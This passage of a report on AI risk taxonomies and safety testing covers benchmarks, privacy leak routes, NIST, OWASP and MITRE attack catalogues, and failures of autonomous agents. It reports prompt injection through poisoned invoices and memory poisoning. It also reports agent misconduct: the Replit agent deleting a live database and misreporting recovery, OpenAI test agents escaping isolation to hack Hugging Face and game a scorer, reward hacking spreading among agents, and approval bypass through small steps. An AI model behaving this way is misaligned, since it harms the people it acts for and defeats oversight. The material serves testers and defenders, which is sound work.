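Violent crime was the smallest problem on plain requests but had the largest increase under attack, so a deployer who looked only at plain requests would underestimate it. The figures for plain requests are rough. With 24 requests per category and eight systems, 1.56% is 3 replies out of 192. The requests also aren't a random sample, since MLCommons chose ones that most systems in an earlier trial had handled safely but at least two had not.

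The automated judge is a bigger concern. Against human labels, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of replies even if all of them were safe, and the measured violation rate under attack was 18.65%. Perhaps the labelled sample contained more hard cases. Either way, the error rates make it difficult to say how many replies were unsafe.

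Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe replies to attacks than to plain requests. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the rewritten requests. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which, and they also suspect that the judge failed to decode some replies. They plan a new judge and a larger set of human labels for version 1.1.

Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralis v0.1*, present 6,448 prompts from six Asian countries and territories, written by local teams in English and then translated into local languages. Each prompt pairs a harmless question with a harmless picture, and the two become a problem only when combined in a particular place. In one example, a user asks about packing an e-cigarette, which is unremarkable in most countries, but bringing one into Singapore is illegal. In another, the user asks whether to give someone a clock, which is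 physically harmless, but the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral. Parrish and colleagues therefore score safety and cultural appropriateness separately, so a reply that recommends the clock is safe but inappropriate. Version 1.0 of AILuminate, by contrast, applied one policy everywhere and followed US cultural norms.

Agents need tests of their actions as well as their replies. MLCommons (2025) asked experts what evaluations they would want before launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) issued a release candidate for version 0.1 of a "maturity ladder" for agents, mainly to collect feedback. The ladder is based partly on the idea that an agent may work well in ordinary conditions before anyone has shown that it can resist attackers. The ladder is much less developed than the chatbot tests.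 MLCommons (2026) is already encouraging organisations to use those tests, along with its risk labels, when they assess vendors.

### Categories from laws and company policies

AILuminate's categories came from a working group's consensus, while those of an earlier project, AIR 2024, came from existing government and company rules. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) identifies 314 types of risk in policies from the European Union, the United States, China and AI companies. The accompanying benchmark, *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), lists the sources as 8 government frameworks and 16 policies from 9 companies. The 314 types are grouped into 45 categories, then 16, then 4. Content safety is one of the four broadest categories, alongside system and operational risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks.

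This approach lets a compliance team trace a failed test back to a rule, but it leaves few prompts for each type of risk. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per type, while each AILuminate set has 1,000 per category.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) assesses AIR-Bench against a checklist. It credits the benchmark for checking its automated judge against people, which showed a chance-corrected agreement of 0.86. But it finds no discussion of how the scores translate into risk once a system is in use, and no established way to keep up with changes in how people use AI.

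Later benchmarks still draw on policy texts. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses five language models to apply rules extracted from such texts to each item, and keeps the item only if at least four agree. Human labels matched the agreed labels 81.6% of the time on average. Discarding disputed items makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the borderline cases where a deployer most needs a clear rule.

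## Privacy and security threats

Privacy and security failures are harder to recognise from text alone than a racist rant or a bomb recipe. The same sentence can be routine for one recipient and a serious privacy breach for another, and a security failure may not appear in the text at all. Testers therefore need to know where information came from, who received it, and who influenced the system.

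### Four routes to a privacy breach

Private information can reach the wrong person by four routes.

| Route | Example | What a tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised training data | A chatbot recites a stranger's home address that was in its training text | Whether replies reproduce personal records known to be in the training data |
| Documents and records the system can read | The payment assistant tells one client another client's bank details | Whether fake records, planted for the test, turn up in replies to the wrong people |
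| Other users or sessions | The companion repeats to one user what another confided | Whether anything typed in one test account surfaces in a second |
| Inference | The companion works out that a user is pregnant | Whether the system states or acts on a secret that nobody told it |

The leak routes need different fixes. The company behind the payment assistant licenses its model, so it can't remove an address from the training data, but it can limit which records the assistant opens for each client and keep clients' sessions apart. If its testers reported only one overall leak rate, its engineers wouldn't know which route to work on.

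MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE still updates, has an entry on data leakage that covers three of the routes: training data, connected data sources and other users. It leaves out inference, in which the system deduces private information that it doesn't store, so a filter that searches replies for known secrets would miss it. Suppose a user of the companion, on a tablet she shares with her family, mentions nausea, a clinic appointment and giving up wine. If the companion then congratulates her on her pregnancy, it has disclosed something she never told it.

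An attacker can also learn something private about the training data without extracting any of it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists membership inference as a privacy attack, in which the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. That is harmful in itself if, for example, all the records came from patients at an HIV clinic.

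### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argued that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. For example, patients expect a doctor to discuss their test results with a specialist but not with their employer. In its usual form, the theory describes a flow by five features: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms of the transfer, such as confidentiality or a legal duty.

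A list of forbidden data types covers only one of the five. The payment assistant may show a freelancer's account number to a bookkeeper who is checking a payment, and it has to send the number to the bank, but it shouldn't give the number to another supplier who asks by email. The type of information is the same in all three cases, so a list of types can't distinguish them. Forbidding account numbers would prevent the assistant from doing its job, which is the problem with applying AILuminate's privacy category to it literally. Leaving them off the list would allow the assistant to give the number to the other supplier.

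Lists also miss information that doesn't look sensitive. Suppose the assistant tells a supplier that the business has moved all its July payments to September. The message contains no names, account numbers or medical details, but it suggests that the business is short of cash.

Contextual integrity is harder to apply than a list of sensitive information. Someone has to write down the norms for each setting, and people disagree about them. Some employees would expect their manager to see a sick note, while others would object. Labellers also need to know who sent and received each message, which is often unclear from a single prompt and reply. A list still works well for the few things, such as passwords, that should hardly ever appear in a reply.

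Juneja and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of judgement in *MAGPIE*, a benchmark of 200 tasks in which several agents have to work together. Private information is essential to each task, so an agent can't succeed by refusing to discuss anything sensitive. Even with no attacker involved, GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%, despite explicit instructions not to disclose it.

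Those rates are a poor estimate of how often the payment assistant would leak secrets, because the tasks give agents an unusually strong reason to share them and newer models have replaced both of the models tested. But the results are good evidence that telling an agent to keep something private is weak protection. The assistant's makers should also restrict which records it can open.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

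Security threats involve an adversary. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The table applies these categories to the poisoned invoice and to an attack in which someone corrupts a model's training data.

| Feature | Hidden text in an invoice | Corrupted training data |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Generative | Generative |
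| Life-cycle stage | Deployment, when the assistant reads its email | Training, before the assistant exists |
| Attacker's goal | Redirect a payment | Make the model misbehave when it meets a chosen phrase |
| Capabilities and access | Can email the business | Can get documents into the training data |
| Knowledge | The business uses AI to pay invoices | Where the developer collects text |

Filling in the table also shows who could stop each attack. The business can inspect incoming invoices, but it has to rely on the model's developer to check the training data. Many more people can send an email than can tamper with a training set, so the business should probably test the invoice attack first.

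The index by Vassilev and colleagues groups attacks on generative AI under five headings. Availability violations stop a system from working, integrity violations make it do the wrong thing, and privacy compromises expose information. Misuse violations get around restrictions on the system's use. Supply chain attacks corrupt a component, such as a model, before it reaches the people who build the system. The taxonomy mixes two ways of sorting, because the first four headings describe an attack's goal and the fifth describes its route.

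The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy excludes failures that involve no adversary, such as inaccuracy caused by a design flaw. If the payment assistant misreads a decimal point and overpays a supplier, the taxonomy has no category for that error.

NIST has since taken a broader view of security. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), it asked developers and researchers about three kinds of risk: attacks on a model during training or use, deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that may still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by pursuing the wrong objective. The request covers agents that can change things outside themselves, which includes the payment assistant but excludes a companion that only talks. NIST also recognises that not every threat applies to every agent, and asks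 how to assess a particular agent.

In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition, SP 2400-102, and invited comments until December 18. The main change is the focus on agents. The 2025 edition has less than a page on agent security, while the draft concentrates on attacks against agentic systems and how to mitigate them, and adds a separate index of those attacks. The draft keeps the basic arrangement by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

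The draft also replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence (SI)", which is confusing because many people use "superintelligence" for hypothetical machines that far surpass humans. According to NIST's bulletin, the draft is for anyone responsible for designing, deploying or evaluating SI systems, and the term seems to cover the same systems that the 2025 edition calls AI. NIST may still revise the draft, so test reports that use its categories should give the version, as should reports that use Cisco's codes.

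### OWASP's ten risks for agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, published a list for AI agents in December 2025. It supplements OWASP's older top ten for applications built on language models. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the list, and its reviewers included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute (OWASP, 2025).

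*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) summarises the entries and names incidents for some of them. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives short definitions. For testing, it is useful to distinguish weaknesses (flaws that exist before anyone attacks), techniques (what an attacker does) and outcomes (what the system ends up doing), though OWASP doesn't divide its entries this way.

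| Entry | What it describes | Incident named | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions redirect an agent | EchoLeak | Technique |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q | Outcome |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | An agent reuses, escalates or leaks access it has inherited | None | Outcome |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An agent depends on a compromised tool, prompt, plugin or other agent | GitHub MCP exploit | Weakness |
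| 5. Unexpected code execution | An agent runs unsafe code without isolation or review | AutoGPT | Outcome |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Planted material in an agent's memory or reference data changes its later behaviour | Gemini memory attack | Technique |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents accept messages without verifying the sender | None | Weakness |
| 8. Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads through connected agents | None | Outcome |
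| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | Someone exploits people's excessive trust in an agent | None | Technique |
| 10. Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent acts maliciously while appearing legitimate | Replit | Outcome |

Some of these labels are debatable. Tool misuse, for example, is also something attackers set out to cause. But whether an entry is a weakness, a technique or an outcome affects how to test for it. Engineers can often find a weakness by inspecting the design, such as by checking whether agents verify who sent a message. Red-teamers have to try a technique to see whether it works. Testers should watch for outcomes in every test, since an agent might misuse a tool because of a hidden instruction, a planted memory or its own mistake.

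One attack can also match several entries. Entries 1, 2 and 9 all apply if a poisoned invoice redirects the payment assistant, the assistant misuses its payment tool, and its confident explanation persuades a bookkeeper to approve the transfer. A report that counted each entry separately would record this one stolen payment as three failures.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these "are not theoretical risks", but they name incidents for only six of the ten. The other four may still be serious, although the case made for them there relies more on expert judgement. OWASP calls the list a "clear starting point", and it is sensible to use it that way. A threat model for a payment assistant that works alone can leave out insecure communication between agents until the business connects the assistant to a supplier's agent. The companion has no tools to misuse, but it may have a memory that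 someone could poison, and its users may trust it too much.

### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is much more detailed than OWASP's list. It separates tactics (an attacker's aims) from techniques (ways to achieve them). The July 2026 version has 16 tactics, which fall roughly into five groups.

| Group | Tactics and the attacker's aim |
|---|---|
| Preparing | Reconnaissance: gather information about the AI system. Resource development: obtain accounts, infrastructure or other resources. AI attack staging: tailor the attack to the target. |
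| Getting in | AI model access: gain some level of access to the model. Initial access: gain a first foothold in the system. Execution: run malicious code. |
| Staying and spreading | Persistence: keep the foothold. Privilege escalation: gain higher permissions. Defense evasion: avoid detection. Credential access: steal account names and passwords. Lateral movement: reach other parts of the system. Command and control: communicate with compromised systems. |
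| Finding and taking information | Discovery: learn about the AI environment. Collection: gather useful information. Exfiltration: steal it. |
| Doing damage | Impact: manipulate, interrupt or destroy AI systems and data, or erode confidence in them. |

Fourteen of these tactics correspond to ones in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The exceptions are AI model access and AI attack staging. A security team that already uses ATT&CK can therefore add attacks on AI systems to its existing plans without learning a new scheme.

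ATLAS mostly separates aims from methods. It lists jailbreaking once, as a technique, and explains that attackers may use it to evade defences, gain privileges or control an agent remotely. A few names are less clear. "LLM Data Leakage" sounds like an outcome, but the entry describes the technique of writing prompts that induce a model to reveal sensitive information. ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do, so it offers little help with accidents.

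MITRE also labels each technique with the kinds of system it applies to and its maturity. "Feasible" means that researchers have shown the technique can work, "demonstrated" means that someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" means that attackers have used it. For example, MITRE rates jailbreaking as realized and abuse of an agent's tools as demonstrated. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones.

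The maturity labels can be out of date. An entry on deepfake phishing is labeled "feasible", although it cites many reported cases, including an alleged $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup. A team that filtered for realized techniques would miss it. So would a team that filtered for agentic AI, because the entry's only platform label is "Enterprise". This would be a serious omission for a business whose staff approve the payment assistant's large transfers by video call.

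ATLAS is growing quickly. Cunningham and Dotter report that a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, helped develop more than 45 new techniques and subtechniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. MITRE now updates it every month, so a test plan based on last year's version probably leaves out many attacks on agents.

MITRE (2026) also applied ATLAS to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. The team mapped attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS, laid out their steps in order, and identified chokepoints, the techniques that adversaries rely on. This is a good way to reduce a long catalogue to a short list of priorities. In the payment assistant, the missing confirmation step for new account numbers might be a chokepoint, because several attacks could depend on it.

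### How often prompt injection works

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports one of the largest public tests of attacks on agents, a competition in which participants attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. They submitted 1.8 million prompt injections, and more than 60,000 made an agent break its rules. The violations included unauthorised access to data and illicit financial actions, both of which matter for the payment assistant. The competition used "prompt injection" broadly, for both messages that attackers typed directly to an agent and instructions hidden in material it read.

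The overall attack success rate was a little over 3%, or about one attempt in 30, but a fraudster can send many invoices. If every attempt had an independent one-in-30 chance, the chance of at least one success would be 49% after 20 attempts and 97% after 100. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures, which helps them, while a business might notice a flood of strange invoices and block the sender.

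Zou and colleagues also turned a selection of the successful attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke their rules on most of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 queries. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more robust. The models date from 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models, but a business still shouldn't assume a more capable model will be safer against hidden instructions.

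For a deployed product, the more useful measure is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a realistic number of attempts. If the payment assistant's makers estimate that a fraudster could send 50 invoices before anyone noticed, they might report the share of attack scenarios in which at least one of the 50 worked. They should also report the success rate per attempt, because a fall from 3% to 0.3% is a real improvement even if a persistent attacker can still get through.

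### Counting a breach that is also a leak

A security breach often harms privacy too. In EchoLeak, an incident that Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite as an example of goal hijacking, hidden prompts turned an AI assistant into a tool for stealing data. The payment assistant could fail in the same way because it reads messages from outsiders, can access private records and can send email.

Such an event belongs under both security and privacy, so adding the two categories' totals counts it twice. Suppose testers give the payment assistant 200 poisoned invoices and 200 ordinary requests.

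| Test | Runs | Failed runs | Failed runs that expose a client's details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned invoices | 200 | 16 | 12 |
| Ordinary requests | 200 | 5 | 5 |

The 21 failed runs include 16 security failures and 17 privacy failures. Adding these two counts gives 33 because 12 runs belong to both groups. If the testers keep one record for each run, with its route and harm labels, they can report security and privacy separately and count each failed run once in the total.

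These records also show what to fix. Better protection against hidden instructions might prevent 12 of the 17 privacy failures. That protection would not prevent the other five, in which the assistant disclosed a client's details in response to an ordinary request. Those require tighter limits on who can see what. If the business estimates that a leak would cost it $50,000, its risk assessment should count that sum only once, even if the leak appears under two headings.

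Counting distinct published attack codes does not reliably remove duplicates. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection, their term for instructions hidden in outside material, under availability, integrity and privacy, but give it the same code each time, so it would be counted once. Model poisoning has a different code under each of three headings, so it could be counted three times.

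## Failures of autonomous agents

An agent can do serious damage without being attacked or writing anything offensive. When the payment assistant pays an overdue bill without approval, the invoice may be genuine and the assistant's messages polite. A content filter would flag nothing, and a red team that only tried attacks could easily miss the problem.

### Three ways to go off course

The second version of Cisco's framework has a category for such cases, "Agentic Autonomy Failures". Cisco divides it into three techniques.

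| Technique | What the agent does | Example | What a tester must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency | Acts beyond its authority, for instance by skipping an approval or using a tool outside the task | The assistant pays a bill without approval | What the business authorised |
| Goal drift | Changes course on its own, by adding unauthorised work, replacing its goal or wearing down its own limits | The assistant starts delaying bills to keep the bank balance high | What the original goal was |
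| Reward hacking | Pursues the appearance of success, for instance by gaming a metric or getting around a check | The assistant marks invoices as paid without paying them | What success meant, and how the business measured it |

An agent shows excessive agency when it does something its software allows but its user or operator hasn't agreed to. For example, an assistant's payment tool might accept any amount, even though the owner has told the assistant to ask before sending more than $500. If the assistant sends $10,000 without asking, testers who know only what the tool allows can't recognise the failure, so someone has to write down the limits on what the assistant may do before the test.

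One run can fit several techniques and should be labeled with each of them. For example, an assistant that edits accounting records without authorization to make unpaid invoices look paid has both exceeded its authority and gamed its measure of success.

### Telling drift from hijacking

Cisco distinguishes drift from goal hijacking by whether an outside instruction caused the change. The distinction matters because the two call for different remedies. If the assistant starts delaying bills because of an instruction in an email, the business should restrict what the assistant reads or how it treats that material. If there was no such instruction, better remedies are a fixed statement of the task and an independent check on the results.

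A weakness of the rule is that "drift" is partly a default label. A labeller may find no outside instruction only because the log is incomplete.

Researchers also use "goal drift" more broadly than Cisco does. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines it as a tendency to deviate from a baseline when an agent faces competing goals in its environment, or after it has pursued another goal as a means to an end. All the agents it evaluated tended to drift more in settings that combined long, changing tasks with adversarial pressure. If that pressure took the form of an instruction, Cisco would call the result hijacking, so drift rates from this research aren't comparable with rates that follow Cisco's definition.

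An agent can be influenced by a history it inherits from another agent, which is neither an instruction nor its own doing. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a trading simulation. Recent models mostly kept to the goal under pressure, but when they took over a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted from it, they often drifted too and failed to correct themselves. A business that upgrades the model behind its payment assistant but keeps the old logs could have the same problem, and tests that start every run with a clean history would miss it.

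It would be more informative to record whether each change came from an explicit instruction, came from an example in the material the agent read, or had no source the labeller could find.

### Microsoft's taxonomy

Microsoft's AI red team published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. The team started from its own tests of the company's agents, then refined the taxonomy with colleagues and outside practitioners, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*.

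The taxonomy classifies each failure as either security or safety, and as either novel or existing. Security failures damage the confidentiality, availability or integrity of the system, while safety failures affect the responsible use of AI and often harm users or society. Novel failures occur only in agents. Existing failures also occur in other AI systems but are more likely or more damaging in agents. The examples below are Microsoft's, except for the novel safety failure, which is an illustration.

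| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | An attacker impersonates an agent or manipulates the flow of work between agents | Two agents each assume that the other has checked an invoice |
| Existing | An attacker plants false material in an agent's memory | Bias; hallucination |

The unapproved payment is hard to place in Microsoft's grid because it harms the user, which suggests a safety failure, but also changes the business's accounts without authorisation, which looks like a loss of integrity. Microsoft sorts failures mainly by their effects, whereas Cisco's three techniques describe how the agent went wrong. A team could use Microsoft's grid to identify who or what might be harmed, and Cisco's techniques to decide what behaviour to look for.

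The second edition followed in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) lists seven additions:

- compromised plugins, tools and other components
- goal hijacking
- agents that falsely claim extra permissions from other agents
- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen
- planted material that biases the rest of a long session
- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
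- disclosure of an agent's internal design

All seven additions either involve an attacker or matter mainly because they help one. This is to be expected, because the new evidence came from a year of red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. But a team that tested only the additions would miss the overdue bill. Microsoft also uses "goal hijacking" more narrowly than Cisco does, to mean instructions that seem to fit the task but redirect the agent.

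### The deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been building an app with the agent for nine days. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

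The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal what it had done, but also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The false claim may therefore have resulted from missing information. The agent's explanation that it had panicked is weak evidence because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour that does not reflect the actual cause.

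Cisco classifies the deletion as excessive agency because the agent exceeded its authority and ignored an order to stop, with no attacker involved. The definitions overlap slightly, since Cisco also lists the erosion of stop conditions over a long session under goal drift. But goal drift requires a materially different objective, and there is no sign that the agent had stopped trying to build the app. The published accounts also support overreach much better than malice, which OWASP's label for the incident, "rogue agents", implies.

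The design of the product also made the mistake possible. Development and live data shared one database, and the freeze was only an instruction that the software did not enforce. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive responded with automatic separation of the two databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. With separate databases, the same behaviour would have destroyed only test data.

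### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities and intended each agent to work in isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents instead improvised a message board, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls these actions unintended and a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

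Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already got the correct answer by cheating, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face partly to learn how to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

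OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, over 90% quickly took part, although they recognised that it was out of scope and unethical. The investigators spent six days on site and relied on OpenAI for their data. OpenAI could also redact their report, but they write that, apart from the redactions they flag, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

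Cisco classifies the incident as reward hacking combined with excessive agency. There is also some evidence of goal drift, because OpenAI found agents that set aside their own tasks to gain access and information for the group.

The result of Cisco's test can depend heavily on whether testers treat one agent or the whole group as the system. In one case, an agent hesitated because its next step was unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. This looks like hijacking if the system is the single agent, because the instruction came from outside it, but not if the system is the whole group, because no outsider was involved. Testers should decide which they are judging before they apply the label.

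People also disagree about how much the models are to blame. Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, argues that calling them "rogue" explains little, because people had switched off safety filters and the isolation was weaker than the testers assumed. Results from a test OpenAI built after the incident partly support this. The models' propensity to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

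But the configuration only partly explains what happened. OpenAI also found that probing the limits of the test environment became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had rewarded it. Some agents read the same message board and declined to take part. A threat model for this kind of test needs to include both the agents' tendency to cheat and the access that allowed cheating to become a break-in.

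### What a content checklist would have recorded

Almost none of this would have fallen under AILuminate's 12 content categories. The table's autonomy labels use Cisco's definitions but apply them to individual events, a finer level of detail than Cisco used.

| Event | Autonomy label | AILuminate category |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes live data during a freeze | Excessive agency | None |
| The agent wrongly says that the data are gone for good | None | None |
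| Agents try to fool the scorer | Reward hacking | None |
| Agents communicate through a forbidden channel | Excessive agency | None |
| Agents abandon their own tasks to help the group | Goal drift, or hijacking if another agent told them to | None |
| Agents break into another company's systems | Excessive agency | Perhaps non-violent crimes |

Even the one possible match would have been of little use. The agents were assigned to write attacks on software, so a filter for hacking would have flagged honest attempts at the test as well as the real break-in. The break-in differed from those attempts in its target and in being unauthorised.

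The false claim about the lost data has no label in either column. AILuminate's category for specialised advice doesn't cover database recovery. Adding autonomy to a content checklist would therefore still miss this kind of harmful false statement, and developers of a coding agent would need to add their own category for incorrect reports by the agent about its work.

### Judging the whole run

Testers often can't detect an autonomy failure from a single message. An agent that reports "Payment sent" may have made an approved payment or committed a violation by making an unapproved one. To determine which, a tester needs the instructions, the tool calls, the approvals and the final state of the accounts.

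Microsoft's red-teamers often got past human approval with chains of small steps that did not clearly need review individually but did in combination. Detecting such a chain requires analyzing the full session, which most of the systems they tested could not do. The payment assistant, for example, could send a new supplier $4,900 without approval by making ten payments of $490, each below a $500 approval limit.

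People can also misjudge isolated signals. The first note on OpenAI's improvised message board, in May, only asked other agents for a missing file. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced a monitoring tool's June 27 alert to the message board. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alerts are false.

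Cisco's definitions of the three techniques apply to the full run and also cover what happens after an agent has gone wrong. For example, the payment assistant might schedule a payment without the required approval.

| What happens next | How Cisco's rules would probably score it |
|---|---|
| The assistant notices the mistake and cancels the payment at once | No failure, because the agent corrected a brief deviation on its own |
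| The bookkeeper notices and cancels the payment | Failure, because a user's intervention is not self-correction |
| The money leaves, and a verified reversal fully restores the accounts | Possibly no failure by outcome, but the violation stays in the audit record |
| The money leaves and the business recovers half | Failure |

Under these rules, fully recovering SaaStr's database might remove the outcome label, but the agent would still have broken the freeze. No rollback could fully undo the Hugging Face intrusion, because nobody can make a copied secret private again.

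It makes sense not to credit the agent when a person stops a harmful action, since the next user may not be watching. Deployers also want to know whether their controls work. Suppose an assistant attempts an unauthorised payment in 10 of 200 test runs, and a confirmation step stops 8 of them. The assistant fails in 5% of runs, and the payment goes through in 1%. Reporting both rates shows how well the confirmation step works and how much the deployer relies on it.

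Testers should also count the deviations that an agent corrects on its own. If these become more common after an update, the developers have good reason to investigate, even if the failure rate has not yet changed.

### Failures among several agents

Some failures arise only when agents interact. The first version of the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* named collusion between agents and abuse of the software that coordinates them. In one of the failures Microsoft added, a compromised agent claims a false identity or inflated permissions, and a coordinating agent accepts the claim without checking it. OpenAI also identified unauthorised communication and agents adopting goals from one another in the Hugging Face incident.

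*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study whether cheating spreads between agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was faulty and rejected correct code. The agent could honestly submit the correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

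In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier work, with each piece of code labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, with an empty record | 33% |
| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record contains a cheat that an AI reviewer has judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

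Vaid traced the jump from 7% to 33% to one sentence in the team instructions, rather than to teamwork itself. The sentence told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone were given it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it. A small change in the wording of a test can therefore change the measured rate of reward hacking severalfold.

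The effect of the accepted cheat is more clearly social. When Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label, they copied it far more often if it was labelled "accepted". Blocking bad submissions was not enough to prevent cheating while other agents could still read them. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the results cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was labelled "accepted". One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents held the share to 12%. In smaller teams, though, a warning was much less effective if it came after a cheat had been recorded as accepted, and 82%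 of agents still cheated.

Cheating carried over to new problems only under some conditions. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate fell to 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

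Models also differed greatly. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 17% to 58% in one OpenAI model and from 9% to 86% in another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That ranking may not hold elsewhere. In another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results are therefore strong evidence that cheating can spread, but they don't show how often it starts in deployed products. The percentages also might not apply to payments.

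The makers of a payment assistant have a reason to test it alongside other copies of itself. Suppose several copies share a log, and one entry shows an unapproved payment marked "completed". Testers could run the same overdue bill with that entry, with the entry marked "reversed after review" instead, and with an empty log. If unapproved payments rise only when the entry is marked "completed", a test of one assistant with a clean history would have missed the problem, and the makers should keep rejected and unauthorised actions out of what the other copies read.

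## Governance risks and the categories that rules require

Testers can find content, privacy, security and autonomy failures by running a system and watching what it does. Governance failures lie in the organisation around the system: who is responsible for it, what people have written down, and whether anyone can reconstruct a decision afterwards.

| Governance risk | Example | Where an evaluator would look |
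|---|---|---|
| Unclear accountability | The payment assistant's maker thinks the customer sets the payment limit, and the customer thinks the maker does | The contract, and interviews with both |
| Missing documentation | Nobody recorded which version of the model was running in March | Release records |
| Untraceable decisions | The log shows a payment but not the invoice or approval behind it | Logs for a sample of past payments |
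| Breach of law | The companion doesn't tell users in the EU that they are talking to an AI | The product itself, and a lawyer's review |
| Untested uses | A business tests the assistant on supplier invoices, then starts paying wages with it | The test plan, compared with logs of actual use |

IBM's *AI risk atlas* (2025), a public catalogue of risks from AI models, has seven entries under governance. Three concern a lack of transparency about the data, the model or the system, and three concern testing that is incorrect, unrepresentative or not diverse enough. The last is "incomplete usage definition", where nobody has properly specified what the model is for.

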